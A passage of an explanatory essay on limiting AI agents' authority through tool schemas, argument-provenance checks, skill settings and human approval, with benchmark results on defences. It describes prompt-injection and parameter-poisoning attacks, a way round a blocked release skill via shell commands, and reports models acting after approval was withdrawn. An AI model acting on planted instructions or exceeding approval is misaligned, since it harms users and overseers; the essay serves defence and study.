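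A reviewer who approves the values also needs to understand them. A reviewer looking at Atlassian's list would have seen 883 identifiers with nothing to show that they referred to sites, and few people would have looked up each one. Almost anyone would have objected to the message "This will permanently delete 883 customer sites". The procedure can generate this message from its inputs before the approval step, so that the reviewer can tell what they are approving.

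Checks in the procedure itself should usually come first. They apply to every run, even when the person starting it is tired, rushed or dishonest, and they take little effort to repeat. Examples are Amazon's minimum capacity and a test that each identifier belongs to an app. But like the bank's definition of valid balances, these checks cover only what someone thought to write down. If Atlassian's list had contained app identifiers for the wrong customers, that test would have passed every entry.

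For such values, a company can limit how much one run does before anyone notices. If Atlassian's script had paused for an hour after every 30 sites, it would have deleted 60 instead of 883 by the time engineers traced the problem. This assumes they would have traced it just as quickly, which is doubtful because fewer customers would have complained. The company can also make the action reversible. Atlassian decided to adopt "soft deletes", which keep the data for a time so that staff can restore it quickly. In August 2022, it reported that it had begun building delayed and soft deletion and had reduced the number of services able to delete sites.

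These limits hold only if whoever starts the action can't change them. If the person or agent who removes servers can also edit the minimum capacity, the minimum is just another parameter they can set. An emergency option to skip the checks, which tool authors often add for good reasons, creates the same problem. A company that wants to restrict an agent has to leave such options out of the agent's version of the tool and run that version from an account without administrator rights.

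## Tool-call schemas and who fills in the arguments

A language model learns what a tool offers from the tool's schema, a machine-checked description of the arguments that a tool call may contain. The company lets the model choose the value of each argument in the schema. It can keep a choice for itself by having its own code supply the value instead.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a tool's definition contains a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema that gives each parameter a type, such as text. A developer can also limit a parameter to a fixed list of values, called an enum.

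### One email tool, four schemas

Suppose the company with the rollback agent also wants it to report problems by email. Its engineers could define the recipient in either of these ways:

`"recipient": {"type": "string"}`

`"recipient": {"type": "string", "enum": ["oncall@example.com", "security@example.com"]}`

The first line accepts any text, so the model can write to anyone. The second accepts only the addresses of the on-call engineer and the security team. The engineers can also stop the model from choosing the wording, which gives four versions of the tool.

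| Version | The model fills in | Code fills in | What the model can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recipient and body | Any address and any text | Nothing | Any message to anyone |
| Recipient from a list | One of two addresses and any text | Nothing | Any message to two groups of colleagues |
| Fixed recipient and template | One of 20 services and one of three levels of urgency | The address and the wording | One of 60 reports to the on-call engineer, true or false |
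| No arguments | Nothing | Everything | One fixed alert, whenever the model chooses |

With the first version, an attacker who plants text in the error logs could make the agent send customers' records to an outside address. The second version prevents this, but the model can still write anything to people who trust it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating emails within an organisation as safe, because an attacker could have the agent ask a colleague to approve a risky action or ignore an alert.

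The third version removes this power to persuade. The model can still report a fault that doesn't exist or describe a serious one as minor, but the engineer who gets the report can check the named service. But the agent can't describe a problem the template doesn't cover, such as a pattern of odd complaints, and reporting such problems may be the main reason for having an agent on duty.

The last version gives the agent invocation-only authority. The agent can still send a false alert or fail to send a true one. It can also send the same alert 500 times in a night, and no schema can prevent this, because a schema describes a single call. A limit on repeated calls has to be in the tool's code, as Amazon's minimum server capacity is.

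OpenAI's guide recommends narrow schemas for a different reason, to make calls more reliable. It advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments they already know. For example, if a customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no arguments, and the code should add the order number. This also stops an attacker from redirecting the refund to another order, even if the developer only meant to prevent mistakes.

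Developers can also divide the powers in reverse. The model normally decides whether to call a tool and which one, but a developer can use OpenAI's "tool choice" setting to force it to call one specific function. The application then controls the kind of action and its timing, and the model chooses only the arguments. Whether this is safer than a menu of fixed actions depends on what the arguments allow, since a model forced to call the first email tool could still send anything to anyone.

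### A valid call can still be the wrong one

OpenAI recommends always turning on strict mode, a setting that makes calls reliably follow the schema, so the model can't add an argument of its own or leave out a required one. But strict mode switches off when a fine-tuned model, one that a customer has trained further, makes several calls in one turn. The code that receives the calls should therefore check the arguments again before acting on them.

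Even a perfect check of a value's form can't establish that the value is right. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) gives the example of a tool that searches a customer's transactions. Under its schema, the model fills in a user ID, two dates and some search text. A customer with the ID 123 asks for grocery purchases and adds that the ID to use is 456. The model may then write 456, which passes the check because it is a whole number.

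The amount of harm depends on the application's credentials. If the application queries the transactions with the customer's own login, the server can refuse to show anyone else's. If it uses a single account with access to everything, an attacker can try one ID after another and read every customer's transactions. The Microsoft engineers solved this by deleting the user ID from the schema and having the code take it from the login. The model still chooses the dates and the search text, but a wrong value can only return the wrong part of the customer's own history.

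This can happen without an attack on the agent. In a *Bug Report* on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes asking GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, to show all colours for products of the brand NorthPeak. The developer had turned on strict schemas and expected a call that filtered by brand, but the filter came back empty. The call was valid and would have returned every brand's products. An empty filter is a nuisance in a search tool, but in a deletion tool it could repeat Cloudflare's failure, in which a server treated a missing filter as a request for everything. If a later step runs a text argument as a command, a well-formed value can do anything the tool's credentials allow.

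### Fixing the actions and leaving the arguments open

The action-selector pattern avoids most of these problems by giving the model very little to fill in. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' design, the model only picks from predefined actions and never receives their results.

One case study is a furniture shop's chatbot. Developers first write a list of requests that an honest customer might make. When a message arrives, the software compares its meaning with each request, runs the closest one if the match is good enough, and sends the result straight to the customer. An attacker may be able to word a message so that it matches the wrong request, but every request on the list is presumably safe to run.

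The pattern also allows templates, such as a fixed database query with blanks for the model to fill in. These blanks give the agent parameter authority, so its developers have to consider what the worst permitted value would do.

Plan-then-execute is a looser pattern in which the model does see results. Before reading anything untrusted, it writes a fixed list of the actions it will take. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss called John Doe, the plan has two steps:

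1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body still blank.

Suppose someone sends the user a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads them in the first step, but they can't add a third step or change the email address, because the plan already sets the steps and the address. They can still change the body of the email in any way, so the attacker has in effect gained the second version of the email tool, with a fixed recipient and free text.

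Other requests leave the recipient open too. When a user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to work out who they are from recent emails and meetings, so the plan can't include their addresses. An attacker who sends the user enough emails might get onto the list. If the user asks for a reply to the attacker's email, instructions hidden in that email could make the assistant look up confidential information and include it in the reply using invisible characters.

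Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to both patterns. For an assistant that finds and sorts files, they say that predefined commands "mostly" lose the benefit of a language model, which is finding things from a vague description. Reasonable requests that the developers didn't foresee also fail. Planning in advance is difficult when the choice of one command depends on the result of another, and an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer check whether it found enough data. But they expect little loss for an email assistant, since the contents of an email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes.

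### When an attacker changes only the argument

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attackers can exploit the argument values that plan-then-execute leaves open. In this attack, called parameter poisoning, the agent takes the action the user wanted but uses a value the attacker chose. For example, a user asks the agent to pay someone whose account number is in a protected record. The agent also reads an attacker's text, which gives a different number, and pays that account instead. A guard that watches for unexpected actions misses this, because the user did ask for a payment.

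FactAuthBench is a benchmark of 144 pairs of cases in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office tasks. In each pair, the agent handles the same user request twice, once with no hostile content and once with content that the attacker controls, such as an email, a review or a note on a transaction. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a tool call that the software executes.

Without a defence, attacks on an agent running on the model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 134 of 144 cases (93.06%). Attacks succeeded less often (57.64%) with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but it also completed fewer of the clean tasks.

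| Defence | Qwen3.6-27B: clean tasks completed | Qwen3.6-27B: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o: clean tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 93.06% | 81.94% | 57.64% |
| Spotlighting | 92.36% | 69.44% | 84.72% | 59.72% |
| MELON | 86.81% | 79.17% | 79.17% | 43.06% |
| IPIGuard | 70.83% | 47.92% | 81.94% | 67.36% |
| DRIFT | 86.11% | 39.58% | 79.86% | 37.50% |
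| CaMeL | 43.75% | 0.69% | 39.58% | 2.08% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 9.03% | 73.61% | 5.56% |

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls. IPIGuard plans the tool calls in advance, much as plan-then-execute does. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded more often under IPIGuard than with no defence, which fits Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' warning that a fixed plan doesn't protect the arguments. DRIFT also constrains the parameters and did better than those three on both models, but still let through more than a third of the attacks.

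AuthorityFlow, Wang and colleagues' own defence, begins by splitting everything the agent has read into pieces that each have a single origin, such as a protected record or a stranger's note. A language model then decides which pieces may determine which facts for this request, and the system freezes that decision before checking any arguments. For instance, a review might be allowed to determine whether guests liked a hotel, but not where the agent should send the deposit.

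When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow works out which facts each important argument depends on and where the evidence for them came from. It allows the call only if the evidence supports every fact and comes from a source with permission to determine that fact. The attacker's text supports the wrong account number, but AuthorityFlow blocks the call because the text's source doesn't have permission to determine that number.

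Both tests were necessary. With Qwen3.6-27B, attacks succeeded in 62.50% of cases without the test of the source and in 28.47% without the test of the evidence. Giving each source the same level of trust for every purpose made attacks slightly rarer, but the agent then completed only 59.72% of clean tasks. An agent often needs to rely on a source for one fact even though it shouldn't rely on that source for another.

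Blocking a bad call doesn't finish the user's task. With AuthorityFlow, the Qwen agent completed 27.08% of tasks under attack and the GPT-4o agent completed 20.83%, compared with 27.78% for GPT-4o with no defence. Wang and colleagues then added a step that proposes a corrected argument and checks it again. This raised completion to 58.33% for Qwen and 60.42% for GPT-4o without letting more attacks through.

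In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second model with no tools reads the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies rules about how the program may use it. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but on Qwen3.6-27B it failed more than half of the clean tasks.

Whether CaMeL's extra protection justifies the additional tasks it leaves unfinished depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each one does. If attackers targeted one task in 1,000, these results imply that switching from AuthorityFlow to CaMeL would prevent about one successful attack in every 12,000 tasks and leave about 4,700 more of those tasks unfinished. A company might accept that for large bank transfers, where a person can take over whatever the agent fails to finish, but few would accept it for booking meetings.

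The comparison probably makes AuthorityFlow look better than it is, because the same team built the defence and the benchmark. FactAuthBench tests the weakness that AuthorityFlow addresses, while several of the other defences were designed to stop attacks that trigger new actions. AuthorityFlow also uses a language model as its judge. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, attacks succeeded in 24.31% of cases, and Wang and colleagues say that the judge still needs to become more robust against adversarial reasoning.

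The claim that CaMeL greatly reduces task completion has more support, although that support too comes from teams with competing defences. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) found in *ToolFence* that CaMeL cut the share of clean tasks that Qwen3-max completed from 66.3% to 43.1% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) reports a similar fall on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, from 72.46% to 40.94%. With Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, however, completion fell only from 87.68% to 71.74%, and under attack CaMeL completed more tasks than any other defence in the comparison. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on the model that writes the programs.

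### Tracing each argument to its source

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that permission to use a tool is too coarse a safeguard if the danger lies in where the arguments come from. It recommends recording the source of each argument along with the tool's name and result. A guard can then reject a value with no acceptable source, even if the value looks ordinary.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* presents a guard of this kind, SARA, which sits between the agent and its tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search for the file to get its identifier, so a rule against using anything from a tool's output would make the task impossible. But the search result might also contain an instruction to send a copy to attacker@example.com. SARA distinguishes the file's identifier from the attacker's address by giving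 each argument one of four labels.

| Label | Where the value comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User-bound | The user's request | Alice as the recipient |
| History-bound | An earlier step that SARA allowed, that succeeded and that served the task | The file identifier from the search |
| Safe default | A default that doesn't widen the task | Normal priority for the email |
| Unsupported | None of these | The attacker's address |

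SARA blocks a call if even one argument is unsupported. It also checks that the action fits the user's goal and follows from earlier permitted steps.

An attacker could try to make a bad value look legitimate by having it also appear in the result of a legitimate step. Suppose a planted instruction asks the agent to forward the report to a certain address, and a later search of the contact list returns the same address. SARA records that the address first arrived as part of an instruction, and continues to treat it as unsupported unless the user's request independently supports it. Without this rule, the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 0.65%.

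On AgentDojo's 3,528 attacks, SARA reduced the success rate against a GPT-4o-mini agent from 15.79% to 0.06%, or about two attacks. The share of clean tasks completed fell from 72.46% to 66.67%. When SARA kept its other checks but could not block a call because of its arguments, the success rate of attacks rose to 2.49%, or about 88 attacks. Many of the attacks in that test tried to trigger a new action, so the other checks could catch most of them. SARA also roughly doubled the text the models had to process.

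These figures can't be compared with AuthorityFlow's because the attacks were different. SARA begins its full check only after another model has found text that urges the agent to do something. If a note states a false account number as fact, that model may find no instruction in it, and SARA would then let the payment through without the full check. SARA says that it does not cover mere dependence on outside data, but parameter poisoning exploits this gap.

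Li and colleagues' system, ToolFence, leaves less to a model's judgement. A language model, given only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, first assigns each argument to one of three types. A sensitive argument must come exactly from the request or a trusted record. A derived argument must come from a named field in the output of a named tool. A free argument can have any value. Ordinary software then checks each call against these rules and allows only a set number of uses. If a user asks for one payment of $100 to BillPay, the software blocks a $100 payment to anyone else and a second payment to BillPay.

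In a test with Llama-3.3-70B and another set of attacks, 5.1% of the attacks succeeded against the full system and 24.0% succeeded when Li and colleagues removed the checks on arguments. The checks barely affected the share of tasks the agent completed (44.3% with them and 45.0% without). ToolFence did worse against attackers who spread their instructions over many steps of a long task. Between 20% and 38% of those attacks succeeded, depending on the model, partly because the model that reviews requests for extra permissions sometimes granted too much.

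Someone has to decide which arguments are sensitive, and an argument's name is a poor guide. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) points out that `query` is harmless text in a search tool but a command in a tool that changes a database. It recommends separate rules for each tool and assumes low trust when the source of an important argument is unclear. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) uses a model to specify the permitted source of every security-critical argument before the agent reads any outside data, so that planted text can't influence the rules.

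All these systems share some limits. Exact matching fails when the agent has a good reason to rewrite a value, such as turning "next Friday" into a date. *AGATE* (2026) identifies rewritten parameters and the legitimate reuse of outside text as hard cases for checks that compare content. Allowing rewrites usually means asking a language model whether the new value matches the old one, so the check again depends on a judge that can make mistakes.

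A value can also come from the right source and still be wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, ToolFence wrongly allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The number came from the user, so confirming its origin could not have caught the error. The company might have caught it by requiring the account number to come from the landlord's protected payee record.

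Tracing can also restrict an agent that has bad goals of its own. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) classifies an action as misaligned if an argument that should follow from the context doesn't. It also rejects an action when the context supports a different one equally well, so an agent fails the check if it pays a request it could equally have declined. But the method exempts arguments that the model is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, because they have no source to trace, so a misaligned agent can write anything in a free-text field. Tracing makes the first two of the four email tools safer by checking the recipient, but only a template restricts the body.

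### Who may start a stored procedure

Some products let their users decide whether a model may start a procedure. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services, offers templated messages and workflows for users and, separately, functions for the model to execute. According to a glossary from the software vendor Zuplo, the July 2026 version still describes those functions as model-controlled, meaning the model can find and call them on its own.

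Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a more explicit setting for who can start an action. Users can save a procedure as a "skill", a file of instructions they start by typing its name. According to Anthropic's documentation, both the user and the model can start any skill by default. Adding `disable-model-invocation: true` to the file lets only the user start it, and `user-invocable: false` lets only the model start it. Anthropic recommends the first setting for procedures with side effects, such as releasing software, so that Claude doesn't start a release just because the code looks ready.

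Permission rules can also separate starting a skill from choosing its arguments. The rule `Skill(name)` matches only that exact call, while `Skill(name *)` matches the name with any arguments. A company that writes the second rule out of habit lets the model choose the arguments when permission to start the skill might have been enough.

Claude Code ignores a setting it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so if someone types `disable_model_invocation` with underscores, the model can still start the skill. The setting may not work in other products. Pentyala (2026), in *disable model invocation control when your coding agent auto invokes a skill*, demonstrates it in GitHub's Copilot CLI and describes it as part of the shared standard for skills. But Anthropic's documentation lists it as Anthropic's own addition and warns that skills with such additions fail to upload to claude.ai.

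Reserving a skill for the user doesn't remove the model's ability to do what the skill describes. If Claude tries to start a reserved release skill, Claude Code blocks the call and instructs Claude not to carry out the steps another way. The call can't go through, but the instruction works only if Claude follows it, because an agent with a shell and the release credentials could still run the same commands one by one.

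Even when the user starts a skill, the model usually decides much of what happens next. A skill is mainly text for Claude to follow with its own tools, whereas a reviewed rollback script runs the same steps each time. Claude Code also picks up changes to a skill's file during a session, so an agent allowed to edit the file can rewrite the procedure. If a company wants the user's command to run the same release steps each time, it would have to put them in a script that the agent can't edit and keep the credentials where only that script can use them.

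## When the agent writes the content and a person starts it

When a user starts a release skill in Claude Code, the user decides when the release happens and the model decides much of what it involves. This reverses the division behind the rollback button, and it has become a common way to work with AI. The agent drafts a code change, an email or a command, and a person approves or rejects it. The agent has authoring authority over the draft but can't put it into effect, while the person has something close to invocation-only authority over what the agent wrote. Some tools give the person more control. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets people edit an action's parameters before approving it.

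The main argument for this division is that nothing happens until a person acts. The company can also still have the agent write a fix when a rollback wouldn't help, and the fix doesn't affect the servers until an engineer approves it.

This protects the company only if the engineer understands the draft and could refuse it. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that these conditions may not hold, because the agent usually writes the description the person sees, and requests come so often that people get used to approving them. An engineer may also approve a fix without fully understanding it if the website is down at two in the morning and the agent's fix is the only one available.

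### Reviewing once or reviewing every time

Someone who reviews a procedure in advance has to show that it is safe for every permitted input and starting state. Approving a single draft is easier, because the approver only has to judge it for the values it contains and the system's current state. However, the approver has to do this again for every draft.

Suppose a careful reading takes half an hour and the company acts 300 times a year. Reading a new script each time would take 150 hours, compared with half an hour to review one procedure. An engineer with only five hours to spare could give each script one minute.

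The more scripts the agent writes, the more chances a harmful one has to pass review. If reviewers miss one harmful fault in ten and the agent accidentally writes 20 harmful scripts in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A single harmful fault in a procedure that is reviewed once and reused would have only a 10% chance of getting through, but it would then be present in every run until someone noticed it.

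People who approve actions one at a time can also miss what the actions do together. An engineer might let an agent copy customer records into a report, then an hour later let it send the report to a supplier, forgetting what the report contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the approver what the next action would complete, given everything the agent has already done. A full log contains the same information, but the reviewer would have to piece it together.

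### How often people approve

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Users rejected Claude's plans much more often, 39% of the time.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. To measure attention, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more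 requests.

People working on their own projects would probably be more careful than these testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since it was introducing an alternative. But the decline within sessions is harder to explain by either of these, and it fits what other researchers have found.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. These developers may think of the code as the product and the commands as steps towards it, even though a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions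 without close review more often than the others.

Code reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest tenth of reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study had no direct measure of the code's quality.

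Even an attentive person can't judge a request that doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves all the code in `setup.py`, which the request doesn't show.

### Automatic review of routine requests

Many users had already stopped approving each action. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

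Anthropic responded with auto mode, which it introduced in March 2026 and made the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans that August. Before each action runs, a classifier model labels it safe or risky. Safe actions go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

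The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the testers' study, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused only 6. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would therefore have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the classifier did alone.

Results from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In a tougher test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks designed to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

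Auto mode is probably safer than relying on a person who approves nearly everything, but it removes the separation that originally justified human approval. For routine actions, the agent now chooses both what happens and when, though a classifier can block its actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Restricting what the agent can reach also reduces the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes products, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, that let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off working area, and ask a person only when an action would affect something outside it. Each request the approver sees is then more likely to matter.

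### Pull requests from AI agents

On GitHub, developers propose code changes through pull requests, which others can review before anyone merges them into the project. GitHub's agent, Copilot, can write a change and open a pull request for it. Many projects require at least one approval before a merge.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so somebody else has to approve it. Without this rule, a developer who had Copilot write a change could approve it alone, even though they would need a second person's approval if they had written the same code themselves.

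When Copilot adds code to a pull request, GitHub also waits for a person to click a button before running the project's automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and keys. GitHub advises checking first whether Copilot has changed the workflow files. Administrators can turn off the click requirement. Since August 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), Copilot has changed its pull requests only when someone with write access to the project mentions it in a comment.

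In September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot approve pull requests as well (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, but administrators can turn it on and limit it to certain files. Copilot's approval then counts towards the required number. The announcement mentions no exception for changes that Copilot wrote. Days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent. A company that uses both features should check that Copilot can't be the only approver of its own code, since the same model might miss its own mistakes.

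Even a human approval may show little about who read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studied a financial technology startup where one engineer had an agent review agents' work, then checked the findings against real data. This check could catch false alarms, but the engineer would probably miss the problems the agent missed. Twice, the engineer approved a change on the condition that someone fix a wrong figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, with no mention of the condition or the agent's part in the review.

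### Tying approval to exact content

Even a careful approval is useless if what runs afterwards isn't what was approved. GitHub partly deals with this by cancelling Copilot's approval when anyone adds code to the pull request, as it does with a human reviewer's.

European payment law has a stricter version of the rule. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a bank that applies strong authentication to an online payment to show the customer the amount and payee, and to generate a code valid only for that amount and payee. If Ana approves €100 to Ben and malicious software changes the payment to €900 for someone else, the code becomes invalid and the bank must reject the payment. The bank must also accept each code only once, which stops anyone from using Ana's approval to pay Ben twice.

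The rule is looser when a customer approves many payments together, because the code only has to match the total and the list of payees. If Ana approves €900 for Ben and €100 for Cara, and someone swaps the amounts, the code still matches, although a separate clause requires banks to protect the payment details from tampering. Customers also can't realistically take in every payee in a large batch, as someone pointed out in a question to the European Banking Authority.

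AI agents need a similar rule, but their actions are harder to describe than a payment. Weng sets four conditions:

1. A trusted program describes the action to the person, working from the action itself and not from the agent's summary.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go and what the action will permanently destroy.
3. The agent can't alter the approval screen or answer it.
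4. Only the approved action can run.

To meet the last condition, Weng's prototype computes a digest, a short string derived from the exact text of the approved action. In practice, any change to the text produces a different digest, so the prototype can refuse an altered command.

No program can fully explain every command, so Weng's program treats as risky any action it can't interpret. On 1,330 documented ways of misusing ordinary software, it wrongly presented 10% as harmless. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87% as impossible to inspect. Asking a person about all of those would bring back the large number of requests that made people stop reading them. Trusting more tools would reduce the number of requests but let more misuse through. Weng also acknowledges that an accurate description doesn't guarantee that the person understands it.

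Approving the exact command may still not be enough, because its effect depends on the state of the system. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent. Suppose 12 accounts have been inactive for a year, and an engineer approves a command to delete all such accounts. If the command runs a week later, it might delete 400. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice and then blocks the supplier. The payment request hasn't changed, but the approval should no longer count.

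In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found 17 security flaws of this general type that the makers of three agent products had already fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen didn't show. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For instance, one product ran a script whose contents had changed since a person approved it.

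Santos-Grueiro argues that software should check the approval when the action takes effect, and sets five conditions. The examples below apply these conditions to an engineer who approves a rollback from version 43 to version 41.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The approval is still in force | The engineer hasn't withdrawn it |
| The facts behind it still hold | Version 43 is still running |
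| Earlier steps are complete | The tests of version 41 have finished |
| The action matches the approval exactly | The request names version 41 and the same servers |
| The route is still open | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this run |

All five conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose an engineer approves a change to a support ticket, somebody edits the ticket, and a second engineer approves the change to the edited version but then withdraws that approval. Software that checks each condition separately would find that the first approval is still in force and that the second names the current version. It might then make the change, even though nobody now approves of changing the edited ticket.

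Agents can't be relied on to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro told five models to act only while their approval and its conditions held, then changed the approval or one of its conditions partway through the task. Without warning, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid approval in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. A notice of the change reduced these numbers to 1 and 0. When the models instead had a tool for checking the approval's status, GPT-5.6 Sol usually used it and made 2 unauthorised changes, but Sonnet used it in only 12 runs and made 22.

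### An agent without write access

This check is safest outside the agent's reach. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, coding agents fixed two old bugs in a software library, then asked a separate release service to publish the result. The service held the official copy of the code and the record of approvals. In each run, Santos-Grueiro silently withdrew the approval for the live version after the agent had read it.

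When the service checked only that the code was consistent, the three leading models published to the live version in all 12 runs. When it also checked the approval, they never did, and in 11 of 12 runs they published instead to a test version, which their instructions allowed and for which they had separate approval. In other tests of the method, the full check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

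A company could give its rollback agent the same kind of arrangement. The agent can read the logs but has no credentials for changing the servers, so it can only write a structured request:

`{"operation": "restore", "application": "shop", "version": 41, "running_now": 43}`

A separate job, which the agent can't edit, then does the following:

1. It rejects any request that doesn't fit the schema.
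2. It writes a plain description from the request, such as "Replace version 43 of the shop with version 41", and shows it to an engineer.
3. It stores the engineer's approval with a digest of the request.
4. Just before acting, it checks that the digest matches, that version 43 is still running, and that the engineer hasn't withdrawn the approval.
5. It restores version 41 and marks the approval as used. These have to happen as one indivisible operation, so that nothing can change between the check and the action.

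Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend the same level of detail for a request to publish a make-up quiz. The request lists the student, the opening and closing times, and a digest of the questions, and it can be carried out only if the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it. A teacher who approves this request knows far more about what will happen than one who approves "publish the quiz".

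*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) requires permission for the values in a request, the effect they produce, and the act of starting it. Permission for one doesn't carry over to another, and all three permissions must refer to the same request. In the rollback example, the agent may propose version 41, but that doesn't allow it to start the restoration.

The job can also check requests without asking a person each time. In *Intent Contracts* (2026), one model plans the work and submits a goal to a second model that can act on it. The second model sees the user's messages but not the outside text the planner read, and it is instructed to carry out only the parts of the goal that those messages support. This is a useful defence against planted instructions, but it depends on a model's judgement, and its checks on file changes don't restrict everything a shell command can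 write.

A structured request works well because the engineer only has to understand a few fields. If the agent's request contains a new 500-line script, the job can still guarantee that exactly this script runs, but the engineer has to read all 500 lines to know what it does.

### Repeated work and new work

For repeated, foreseeable work, it is usually better for a person to review a procedure once and let the agent start it. The reviewer can spend days on a procedure that will run hundreds of times, and the agent can act at night without waking anyone. For new work, nobody has a suitable procedure to review, so the agent should draft the action and a person should approve it. This makes sense only if the person has time to study the draft and the work can wait.

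European payment rules make a similar distinction. A customer who sets up a series of payments with the same amount and payee has to authenticate when creating it, but the bank may let the later payments go through without further authentication. If the customer changes the series, the bank must require authentication again.

Work can also move from one division to the other. If engineers have approved nearly the same fix three times, they could turn it into a procedure, review it thoroughly and let the agent run it as written. The agent may have written the procedure, but reviewers can examine it without the time pressure of an outage. Engineers also have fewer drafts to approve, so they can spend more time on each new one.

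Some agents produce more new work than people can read, such as thousands of code changes a week. The company would do better to keep such an agent in a sandbox, make its changes easy to reverse, and save human approval for the few that affect live systems. If people had to approve every change, they would approve most of them without understanding them. Developers seem to want similar safeguards. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

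## What an agent can still choose when it can only start things

An agent that may only start reviewed procedures can't change their steps, but it can still choose whether, when and how often to start each one, and in what order. It can also choose the state in which a procedure runs, by waiting for the right moment or by changing something the procedure depends on. The best-documented failures involving such choices come from people and ordinary software, but an AI agent with the same permissions would have the same choices.

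### When to start

On 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a warning to take shelter immediately from an approaching ballistic missile. State officials had prepared the message in advance, and it would have been the right one to send if a missile had been coming.

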